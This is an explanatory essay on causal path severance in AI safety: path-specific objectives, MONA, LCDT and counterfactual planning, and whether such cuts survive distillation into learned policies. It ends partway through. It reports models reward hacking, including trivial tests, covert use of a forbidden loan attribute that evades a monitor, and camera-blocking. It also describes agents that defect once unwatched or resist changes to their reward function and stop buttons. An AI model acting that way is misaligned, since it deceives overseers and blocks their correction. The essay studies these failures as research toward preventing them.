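# Whether a severed causal path survives when a planner is distilled into a learned policy

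## What it means to cut a causal path, and where the cut can sit

Causal path severance is a way of designing an AI system so that it chooses as if its actions had no effect along one named causal route, although in the world they do. Designers use it when the route runs through something they don't want the system to treat as a tool. For example, a recommender system that earns a point for every click can earn more by showing people things they like, or by slowly making their tastes easier to predict. Nobody knows how to specify which tastes people ought to have, so designers can't reward the right ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose instead to remove whatever the system gains by changing tastes. They call something that needs this protection "delicate state"; a plainer name is "protected variable".

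A designer can make such a cut in a reward formula or in a simulator. But the deployed system is often a neural network trained with the formula, or trained to copy choices made with the simulator, and the network contains neither. The causal theory alone doesn't settle whether the network still behaves as though the path did not exist, because that depends on what the network learned.

### Policies, planners and copies of planners

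A policy is a rule that takes what an agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A reward is a number that scores what happens, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the expected return. A planner instead tries out sequences of actions in a model of what leads to what, and picks the one with the highest predicted return.

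Planning is slow, so engineers often distill a planner (the teacher) into a network (the student) by training the network to reproduce the planner's output. The clearest examples come from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, about 15 billion scores in all, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict them. The network played from its predictions, with no explicit search through future moves, and reached a rating of 2895 in online blitz against humans. It copied its teacher very well but not perfectly, rating 2299 to the teacher's 2711 in a tournament among engines.

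### The graphical test for a control incentive

The standard way to show exactly which causal path a designer wants to cut is a causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces these diagrams with the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a decision node. The person's fitness, which the system tries to raise, is a utility node. Physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker are chance nodes. Solid arrows show that activity affects both the step count and fitness, and that the recommendation affects fitness. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to the decision because the step count is all the system can observe before it chooses. Probabilities for the chance and utility nodes, together with a policy for the decision, determine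 the expected utility, and an optimal policy maximizes it.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable would help it score better on its objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) splits this into two conditions. The agent would benefit if it were given control of the variable, and its actual decision can influence the variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of a man deciding whether to run his sprinkler. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but the sprinkler doesn't affect it, so he has a control incentive over the grass but not over the weather.

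Together, the two conditions give a test that anyone can run by tracing arrows on the diagram. A control incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Whether the incentive exists then depends on the numbers.

The exact definition imagines two copies of the decision, one acting on the world only through the variable *X* and the other acting through everything else. Write $X_d$ for the value *X* would have taken under some alternative decision *d*, and *o* for what the agent observes. There is a control incentive over *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *o* and some *d* give

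$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o],$$

where the left side is the expected utility with *X* set as *d* would have set it, and the agent's decision otherwise unchanged.

A variable that the decision changes but that does not itself affect the utility fails the test, though the agent may still damage it as a side effect. Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if the agent can still control a proxy that moves with it and rewards the same behaviour.

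### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented problem that includes almost every complication about cuts. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. If it takes the long route, it arrives late. The short route is quick, but a person is standing on it, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | pays 1, episode ends | pays 1, episode ends |
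| Take the short way | nothing happens | pays 10, episode ends |
| Push | pays 0, person goes into the river | nothing happens |

An ordinary optimiser pushes and then takes the short route, which earns a return of 10. The diagram has a path from the push through the person's position to the reward, so the test flags the position.

If we now make the position the protected variable and cut the arrow from the agent's action to it, the agent scores each plan as if the person stood where they would have stood anyway, which is on the path. Pushing the person and then trying the short way scores 0, and the long way scores 1, so the agent takes the long way. An objective that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the protected variable is called a path-specific objective. The agent does badly on the uncut return, which counts every effect, getting 1 instead of 10. The designer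 intends this, because the reward never captured everything they cared about, and the agent could earn the other 9 points only by pushing the person into the river.

### What the cut does not forbid

If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent with the cut takes the short way and collects 10. It still responds to where the person is, but it gets no credit for putting them there. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally pushes the person in by mistake and then takes the short way, which is now open. This raises its average return, measured without the cut, to 1.43.

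Some readers will find that callous, and it does separate the cut from two neighbouring ideas.

Cutting the path gives an agent no reason to move a person or keep them in place. An agent with the goal of keeping the person's position fixed, however, has a reason to hold them on the path when they were about to step aside on their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised this difficulty for agents penalised for any change to their environment, which will also resist changes from every other source, including nature and other people. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a recommender that is penalised for shifts in users' preferences and so may try to stop users from developing new interests. The paper summarises the difference as "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence".

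The other is punishment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) sets out the general scheme, in which the agent receives the task reward minus β times a measure of how far the world has moved from some baseline state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two subtler measures. One penalises actions that put desirable states out of reach, and the other penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In the barging task, a simple penalty for pushing would be enough. With a penalty of 11, pushing and taking the short way nets −1, so the long way scores higher. Any penalty above 9 gives the same result.

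But a fine deters the agent only if it exceeds what the agent gains by pushing. If the ice-cream is worth 100, a fine of 11 is too small. The agent with the cut still goes the long way, because it calculates as if the push doesn't open the path, so the larger reward gives it no reason to push. However, if the long way were so narrow that walking it knocked the person into the water, a large enough fine for doing so would stop the agent and the cut would not. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues ask that a protected variable be "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They think people's political beliefs might qualify. A person standing beside a river fits that definition less well.

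### Two places to put the cut

A designer can put the cut in the training reward. Each time the network acts in training, the designer's code computes what the action would have earned if it had not affected the person's position, and the network learns from that reward by trial and error. Or the designer can put the cut in the model that a planner searches, by deleting the arrow from action to position. The result is a cut planner, which finds in its search that pushing does not move the person and so goes the long way. Some designs delete links to other agents' choices in the same way. In an early proposal by Jessica Taylor in 2016, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the agent applies the cut when it makes a decision, by giving the channel the distribution it would have had under some natural default choice and then picking the action that scores best on that assumption.

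A cut in a planner's model lasts longer than a cut in a training reward. The planner consults its model whenever it chooses, so the causal arrow is still missing when it plans in a new town with a new river. The reward exists only during training.

The cut can sit in the reward or in the planner's model, but neither is part of the network's weights, which determine what the deployed system does. A reward is computed outside the network and affects it only through a long series of small adjustments, each made after a particular action in a particular situation. In Ward and colleagues' causal terms, different feedback would have produced different weights, but the way behaviour follows from the weights does not depend on the feedback. Distillation has the same gap, because the student sees situations paired with the planner's choices or scores but does not receive the model with the missing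 arrow. The student may well develop some machinery of its own. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) works with a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that learned to match a tree search, and it cites evidence that such networks look ahead to future moves internally. But training built that machinery to fit the search's outputs and did not copy it from the search.

Many different rules can fit the same outputs. If every training episode of the barging task begins with a person on the path, all of these rules produce the right choice every time: always take the long way; never push; take the long way when there is an upright figure ahead; score each action as if the agent could not affect the person's position. Only the last is the cut, and the others are substitute rules, which give the cut planner's choices on the training data without representing the cut. *The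 behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal computations led to rewarded behaviour, and that quite different computations can earn the same reward in training and then produce different behaviour after deployment.

The theorems about incentives don't close this gap, because they describe optimal policies for a given diagram. Carey and colleagues say that their analysis is independent of an agent's architecture and relies on the agent being capable enough at getting utility. A perfect training score shows that a network is optimal in the situations it met in training, but the theorems don't cover its behavior in other situations.

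### Four senses in which a cut might survive

So "the network kept the cut" can mean at least four things, and two people who disagree about it may have different meanings in mind.

The least demanding requirement is that the network makes the same choices as the cut planner in the situations it trained on. We can check this by counting how often the two agree, and every rule in the list above passes.

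A more demanding test is whether the network agrees with the planner in new situations where causes still work as they did. If the person is already in the river when the episode starts, a network that learned "always take the long way" scores 9 points less than it could. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that the network's rule was not equivalent to the cut. If the person is sitting down, the rule about upright figures no longer applies, so the network's choice depends on whatever else it has learned. Students also reach new situations through their own play. Miłosz and colleagues point out that their network was trained on games played with search, and that it drifts into different positions when it plays without search. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* concludes that an AI system's past behaviour narrows the range of what it might do next but does not determine a single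 answer.

The causal mechanism itself can also change. Suppose a bell by the path did nothing in training but now startles people into the water. A cut planner needs an updated model with this new arrow deleted as well as the old one. A network that learned "never push" has no rule about bells. The Causal Incentives Working Group summarises a 2024 result by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt as showing that an agent needs a causal model to generalise robustly under such shifts. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that knows what the bell does can also use it to get people into the water.

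Finally, the cut might not outlast further training, and developers rarely stop at distillation. Miłosz and colleagues trained their distilled chess network for about two thousand more steps, using reinforcement learning on wins, draws and losses. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9% with no loss of playing strength. A copy trained on puzzles alone improved more at puzzles than any other version but lost roughly 260 rating points in actual play. A network that goes the long way round is at greater risk if the further training uses the uncut return, because that return gives 10 for the push and only 1 for the habit the designer wanted to keep.

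## Cutting the path in the training reward

To cut a path in the reward, a designer has to estimate the reward an action would have received if it had not changed the protected variable but had done everything else it actually did.

### Scoring an action with the path removed

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into an ordinary part, which the agent may use as it likes, and the protected variable, *Z*. To score a candidate action *a*, the designer first chooses a default action $\bar a$, something unremarkable that the agent could have done instead, and assumes some policy π for all later steps. The code works out how *Z* would have developed after the default action and stores those values. Then it runs the candidate action forward, overwrites *Z* at every step with the stored values, and adds up the reward. The result is

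$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right],$$

the expected return when the agent takes *a* and afterwards follows π, while *Z* does what it would have done under $\bar a$. Strictly, the path-specific objective is this quantity minus the return of the default action. The subtraction is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores best.

The stored values must not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly, because any dependence would restore the path. Everything else may depend on the action. For example, if the designer has protected only the user's tastes and a recommendation makes the user more loyal to the service, the agent gets full credit for the loyalty.

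There are three ways to estimate what *Z* would have done, and they ask progressively less of the designer.

| Baseline | Value imputed for *Z* | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | What *Z* would become if a trusted default policy were acting | A simulator good enough to run that other history |
| Assumed drift | What a hand-written rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how *Z* tends to change by itself |
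| Fixed state | The present value of *Z*, held constant | A record of that value, and little natural change |

If the code instead imputes the values that the agent's own policy produces, the path is no longer cut and the formula reduces to the ordinary return. Some older proposals use one of these baselines under another name. For example, a designer who rewards a recommender according to a frozen model of what its users liked at the start uses the fixed-state baseline.

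The barging scores given earlier use the fixed-state baseline, in which the person's position is fixed on the path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the return that includes the 11-point fine for pushing as an "oracle". It represents what the designer wants but usually couldn't write down.

The agent that sometimes acts at random gets an oracle return of 0.9, against 1.43 without the fine. The gap implies that it knocks the person into the river by mistake in about one episode in twenty. Taking the short way afterwards gives such an episode an oracle return of 10 − 11 = −1, whereas taking its usual long way would give 1 − 11 = −10.

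The cut also leaves two plans tied. Pushing the person and then taking the long way earns 1, the same as taking the long way at once, because the push carries no penalty and the code ignores its effect. A small penalty for delay would break the tie. The tie matters for a trained network because the cut removes the reward for pushing without adding any reward for not pushing. When two actions score the same, training has no signal to remove whatever habit the network started with.

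A careless default makes this worse. If the default policy picks among the three actions at random, it pushes the person a third of the time, so after one step the code imputes a clear path a third of the time. In a two-step episode, an agent that wastes the first step can then expect a score of 4, from a one-third chance of 10 for the short way and a two-thirds chance of 1 for falling back on the long way. Pushing also scores 4, because the code ignores the push's effect. Going the long way immediately, as the designer wanted, scores only 1, so the agent would prefer either waiting or pushing and be indifferent between them. This is a good reason to take the default from a policy the designer already trusts.

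### Why the score needs a simulator

The recipe compares two histories, but only one of them happens outside a simulator. People usually address this problem with randomised trials, but a trial doesn't help here.

In a recommender, the protected variable might be the user's tastes. Today's recommendation affects whether the user comes back tomorrow, and the designer is willing to reward that effect. But coming back affects both tomorrow's clicks and how the user's tastes develop. To score the recommendation, we need to know what the user would click if they came back because of it but had the tastes they would have developed after the default recommendation, when they might have stayed away. A trial can show the recommendation to one group and the default to another, but no user both comes back and stays away, and we can't tell from the group averages how the two outcomes are related within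 one person.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if some variable, like the return visit, lies both on a path to the reward that the designer keeps and on one the designer cuts. Farquhar and colleagues apply this result. The problem doesn't arise for effects that take a single time step, but it does in almost any longer task.

In a simulator, a programmer can run both histories with the same random draws and copy the protected variable's values from one into the other. The simulator may be wrong about people, but errors in the stored values don't restore the incentive as long as those values don't depend on the action. The agent trains against a bad forecast of how tastes would develop, but still gets no reward for changing them. The designer also has to draw the causal graph, decide what to protect, and observe the protected variable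 at least partly, which is hard when that variable is someone's beliefs.

### Influence without an incentive

Under the cut, the agent's actions still change the protected variable, and they may change it in the same direction every time.

That is why Farquhar and colleagues ask for stability, which they distinguish from manipulability, or how easily deliberate action can do harm. Their example of something manipulable but stable is a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, making users type out a full command before a program deletes their files makes accidents rare but doesn't stop someone who wants to do damage. A secret password would prevent both accidental and deliberate deletion. A path-specific objective helps most with things that accidents rarely damage but a determined agent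 could.

Armstrong and Gorman pointed out in 2021 that an agent can influence a variable systematically even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues treat mutual information between the protected variable and the agent's utility as the warning sign, meaning that knowing one gives you information about the other. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for interest but not for changed beliefs will still show that content and radicalise the user, even though every step of its training rewards an effect the designer permitted. Its outward behaviour could look the same as that of a recommender trained to radicalise people.

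In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with trained recommender networks, all three baselines slowed the drift in simulated users' tastes. Even a program that picked topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

A single counterexample can prove that something is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a fair assumption for parts of the world that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. They argue that it is also fair for political beliefs, because these have already withstood competing pressures. But those pressures came from other people, newspapers and parties, so withstanding them is little evidence that the beliefs would stay stable under a system that talks to millions of users individually.

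### MONA: cutting every path through later steps

A path-specific objective requires a simulator and a decision about what to protect. A later method, also led by Sebastian Farquhar, needs neither because it cuts the causal path according to time. *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), trains an agent so that no action gets credit for anything that happens after the current step.

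The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, neither of them sufficient alone. Pushing someone into a river and then walking past is an example. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. It looks for the policy

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \Big),$$

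where γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum over the future with an overseer's forecast:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper applies the graphical test for control incentives to both kinds of training. When a MONA agent chooses action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over the state the action immediately produces and the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of these states and rewards. The proof only traces arrows. Under MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for this decision, and no utility node lies downstream of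 them.

A MONA agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect deception within a single step to be easier to catch than a plan spread over many steps.

### What the trained models did

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that use language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

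In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash is given a programming problem in plain English and writes ten test cases for it. A frozen copy of the model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The model being trained then writes code, and most of its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. The researchers told it that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

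Over ten random seeds, models given ordinary training earned more measured reward than models trained with MONA but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. When asked for a function that sorts a list, one ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function for the same problem.

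It isn't obvious why MONA produces good tests here, since an easy test can be just as correct as a thorough one. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the method's developers, tells Filan that the grading model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions, and that the model being trained didn't initially tend to write trivial ones. This is the same kind of tie as in the barging task. MONA removed the pressure to write easy tests, and the good behaviour came from the grader's slight bias and the model's existing habits.

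In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then makes a lending decision from the summary alone. The data include a personal attribute that the decision should ignore. This attribute predicts the rewarded answer perfectly, while the legitimate financial information predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any reference to the attribute in the summary.

Across five seeds, ordinary training produced models that scored higher than is possible without using the attribute, although the monitor found almost nothing. Changing only the attribute in the applications sharply lowered these models' scores. The MONA models scored about as well as a model can without using the attribute, and the change barely affected them.

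In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that the reward favoured mentioning the attribute. The model with ordinary training still used the attribute without openly mentioning it, so inferring its habits from its reward would have been a mistake. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention the attribute before training, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

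The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. The researchers computed the best policy for each planning horizon and took the overseer's forecasts from a policy that does the task as intended. The agent didn't learn to block the camera with a one-step horizon, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. Noisy forecasts made the one-step agent fail at the task more often, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without blocking the camera.

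They also trained neural networks on this task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged ten runs of each method. Ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on the intended behaviour. They then started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the network lost the habit in all three runs. In this case the forecasts were higher for the intended behaviour, so training pushed the network to change. Only removing the reward for the second box might not have been enough.

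Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive. Agents given ordinary training never settled into the collusion the researchers expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

### How outcomes leak back in through approval

The overseer's forecast is the weak point, because the easiest way to improve a forecast is to look at what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the lending task. They let a frozen model finish each episode from the summary, and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the summary. The hack returned, even though training was still myopic. The trained model could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still influence the frozen model. It learned to vary the tone of its summaries according to the forbidden attribute, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

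Kinds of approval can be ranked by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest kind comes from an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which is roughly what the main experiments used. The overseer could also delegate the prediction, for example to a prediction market, but traders might notice that a hack will pay off and bid up its price without telling anyone why. The next two kinds use simulated outcomes, first with the overseer finishing the task and then with the AI finishing it. If the overseer instead waits for the real outcome and credits each action accordingly, the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

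*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) begins to test the middle of this range. Using the data released with the original work, Heath reports that after ordinary training the network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect forecasts, it blocked the camera in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and rewarded the difference between the two estimates.

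In the best run with this learned overseer, the network never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and Heath tested most settings with a single seed. Heath acknowledges that a network that can barely push one box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat with two. The 0% hacking rate is therefore very weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would stop a competent network from hacking.

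### Does short-sighted training give a short-sighted agent?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that it need not. If approval is to train a useful agent, it has to reflect the long-term value of each action, and an agent may have to think about the long term to predict it. Mathematically, any approval function $M(s,a)$ has a matching ordinary reward,

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Under this reward, $M$ is exactly the long-run value of each action, so ordinary training on *R* and myopic training on *M* have the same optimal policies. If finding those policies takes long-range planning, both kinds of training reward it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result and treat it as good news. If the overseer's forecasts are the true values of the best continuation, MONA's optimal policy is also optimal for the ordinary return.

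Ngo also doubted that approval prevents manipulation. In an example that Filan retells, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, including some propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer may be persuaded by the imagined propaganda, or may only see that the book will sell. Either way, the overseer approves the first paragraph, and training strengthens the plan behind it.

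MONA also makes agents less capable, because an overseer has to predict what an ordinary agent would discover by trying. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that baffled expert commentators and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely if ever find such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen the point of it.

The best reply is that mistakes in an ordinary reward have different effects from mistakes in approval. An approval function is equivalent to the reward computed from it, but people don't compute their rewards from approval functions. They write a simple reward and get some of it wrong. If that reward overvalues one state, the agent has a reason to head for that state from far away. If an overseer wrongly approves of one action, training strengthens that action but not the steps that lead up to it.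 A long harmful plan therefore needs approval at each step, from someone who is looking at that step. This protection is weaker when the same person, with the same blind spot, judges all the steps.

Lindner grants that a multi-step hack can be optimal under MONA, but he claims that training is much less likely to find one, because the preparatory steps usually look odd to a person and earn less approval than straightforward work. Filan answers that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees a step's good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve the step, and one who also foresees the means can reject it. Lindner agrees but doubts that such partial foresight is common.

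The frozen-model experiment is a small example of what Filan describes, because the approval reflected only the result of a good-looking decision, not how the model reached it. The main experiments, by contrast, fit Lindner's view that hacks are hard to stumble on when nobody rewards the first step. But they used two-step tasks and a small grid, and models that weren't trying to deceive their overseers. Ngo's point about cognition holds in either case. Myopic training restricts what earns credit, but the network may still think any number of steps ahead.

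### Where the theorems stop

The guarantee for path-specific objectives covers only policies that are optimal for the cut objective. Even an optimal network could have learned a tendency to move people out of its way, as long as that tendency never lowered its score in training.

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA has no guarantee against multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimisation. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, and then be in a position to take the second. They also could not prove that a longer horizon always brings a higher return. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They warn that if developers give a model a lasting character, that character may lead the model to pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.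 Lindner describes the work as mostly about outer alignment, which means preventing bad behaviour that the reward itself encourages. Bad goals that a network has for other reasons are a separate problem.

Only experiments can show what a network does outside its training situations, and those done so far have tested this only a little. In the 2022 work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues measured their recommender networks only in the simulation that trained them. The Camera Dropbox networks started from varied positions, but always in the kind of grid they had trained on. The lending task came closest to a real test. In training, the forbidden attribute always agreed with the rewarded answer. The researchers broke that link by changing the attribute, and the MONA models still ignored the attribute, even in a combination they had never seen. That test changed which facts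 occurred together, but none of these tests gave a network a new causal route to the thing it was supposed to leave alone, as happens when the bell beside the river begins startling people into the water.

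## Cutting the path in the planner's model

A cut planner searches a model from which its programmer has deleted a causal arrow. The effect that the arrow represents still exists in the world, so a system that used only the cut model would make bad predictions and keep seeing evidence that the model is wrong. Two designs from 2021 avoid this by keeping an accurate model for learning and prediction, and altering a copy of it each time the agent has to choose.

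### How LCDT makes a choice

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action based on beliefs and goals. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent takes the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger and Shimi (2021) propose a variant called "lonely" CDT, in which the agent assumes that its action can't influence any other decision, including its own later ones. Those other decisions are the protected variables.

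Hubinger and Shimi want to prevent deception. An agent benefits from deceiving people through what they later decide, so an agent that gets no credit for changing people's decisions has no reason to deceive them. They cut this path broadly because nobody can define deception precisely enough to forbid only deception. They also considered limiting how far ahead the agent plans, but nobody knows how to set a limit that is long enough for the agent to be useful and too short for it to deceive.

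Suppose an agent wants a door open and can either ask a person to open it or say nothing. An LCDT agent goes through four steps.

1. It takes its causal model, in which labels mark the nodes that are agents' decisions. Here these are its own choice to ask and the person's choice to open the door.
2. It cuts the last link on every path from its present decision to another decision. In the altered model the request still reaches the person's ears, but what they hear no longer affects what they choose.
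3. It fills the gap. The person's choice still needs a probability, so the agent averages over a fixed prior $p$ about its own action:
$$\tilde P(h) = \sum_{a'} p(a')\,P(h \mid a').$$
Here $h$ is the person's choice and $a'$ runs over the agent's possible actions. If the prior gives asking a probability of 0.5, and the person opens the door 90% of the time when asked and 10% otherwise, then $\tilde P(\text{open}) = 0.5$.
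4. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in the altered model.

Hubinger and Shimi admit that their agent can't even ask someone to open a door. In the planner's model, the door has a 50% chance of opening whatever the agent does, so the agent won't ask if asking takes any effort.

The prior didn't affect the choice in this example because it changed the forecast equally for both actions. The prior matters only when the agent can influence an outcome without going through another agent, and that outcome also depends on someone whose decision the agent would normally affect. For example, if the agent could force the door open itself, whether that was worth the effort would depend on how likely the person was to open it anyway.

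LCDT would not protect the person in the barging task. A push moves the person's body without passing through any decision of theirs, so the agent has no link to cut, and it pushes. It would ignore the option of asking the person to step aside, because that works only through the person's decision.

### Iterated Imitation

Hubinger and Shimi test decision theories on small invented problems. In Iterated Imitation, an agent plays *n* rounds in which it tries to choose the same action as a human. In all but the last round, it knows what the human will do, and a match earns 1. A match in the last round earns 2*n*. If the agent got every earlier round wrong, the human will copy whatever it does in the last one. Otherwise the human chooses at random between two actions.

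| Policy | Earlier rounds | Last round, on average | Total | Total for *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human every time | *n* − 1 | *n* | 2*n* − 1 | 19 |
| Fail on purpose until the last round | 0 | 2*n* | 2*n* | 20 |

An ordinary CDT agent deliberately gives up nine easy points because failing changes how the human behaves later, which is the basic structure of a long deception.

When the LCDT agent chooses its answer in the first round, it has already cut the links from that answer to the human's last choice and to its own later answers. In its altered model, its current answer therefore doesn't affect its score in the last round. A match earns 1 point and a mismatch earns 0, so it matches, and the same reasoning applies in every round before the last. In the last round, it expects the human's choice to be independent of its own, so it is indifferent between the two answers.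 It averages 19 points, one fewer than the CDT agent.

Another of their problems shows why they want this. An agent passes through training stages, where an overseer is watching, and then deployment stages, where nobody is. It can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent to the next stage. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability *q* expects to earn $q + 4q(1-q)$, which is highest at *q* = 5/8. So an agent following the best policy fixed in advance sometimes cooperates in training so that it can defect in deployment. Hubinger and Shimi quote one third for CDT, but that is the answer to a standard puzzle with different payoffs.

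The LCDT agent cuts the link to the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain or lose in training. In deployment it expects a payoff of 4 from defecting, so it always defects. Hubinger and Shimi want this result because people can then see the bad behaviour in training and correct it. LCDT is meant to stop an agent from hiding bad aims, but it doesn't make those aims good.

### Learning world and planning world

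Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, offers a general way to draw designs like this, using two diagrams for one agent. The learning world is where the agent acts. It contains the environment, the agent's actions and a growing record of what followed what. A learning system turns the record into a predictor that should approximate how the environment really works. The planning world is a model inside the agent's computer, built from that predictor, the current state and a reward function. The agent works out the best policy for the planning world and then performs the same action in the learning world:

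$$\pi(o, s) = \pi^*_p(s),$$

where *o* is the record, *s* the current state and $\pi^*_p$ the optimal policy in the planning world *p*. If *p* is as accurate as the predictor allows, the agent is a factual planner. If the designer has deliberately redrawn it, the agent is a counterfactual planner.

Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal that people can use to replace its reward function when they find a mistake in it. The current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can make none and type in a new function that gives $10^{10000}$ points. If its planning world is accurate, the agent will try to use the terminal, and will fight the people guarding it even with only a 1% chance of winning.

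To prevent this, Holtman reroutes the arrows so that the planning world scores every future step with the function now on the terminal. The agent then gains nothing later by typing in a new function, and loses 10 paperclips today. It still obeys corrections from people, because it builds its next planning world around whatever function the terminal shows. A stop button works similarly. The planning world contains the button but not its effect, so the agent can foresee someone pressing it and still have no direct reason to prevent that.

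After the cut, the agent can still have indirect reasons to interfere with the terminal or its stop button. The cut applies only to the terminal's signal, so the agent might still melt the terminal down to make paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply cheaper scrap metal near the factory. The agent might also plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and it could gain by blocking the stop button first, because threats work better on people who can't reach it.

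In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman maps LCDT onto this scheme. The agent has a reasonably accurate causal model, *B*, and cuts links in it to make *C*. It finds the best action in *C* and performs it in the world that *B* describes. In terms of causal influence diagrams, cutting these links removes the agent's control incentive over later decisions. Holtman points out that the proposal doesn't specify where *B* comes from, how to find its decision nodes, or whether the prior may take account of what has happened so far. Designers could adjust the prior to reduce manipulation, with some loss of effectiveness.

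Ensuring that *B* is accurate is difficult. Holtman notes that a predictor can match every entry in the record without using the agent's action, for instance by storing the record as a lookup table. Such a predictor is the planner's version of a substitute rule. Deleting an arrow from such a model would achieve little, because the model never represented the causal path. Preferring simpler predictors usually helps, as does including random actions in the record.

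Planning in the altered model also requires predictions about situations that may be missing from the training data. One of Holtman's designs answers questions about the future by planning in a world where people always see a blank screen. If the real system always shows an answer, its training data contains no blank screens. Holtman suggests sometimes showing a blank screen, or using past cases in which people saw an answer to an unrelated question.

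### An agent that ignores its approver

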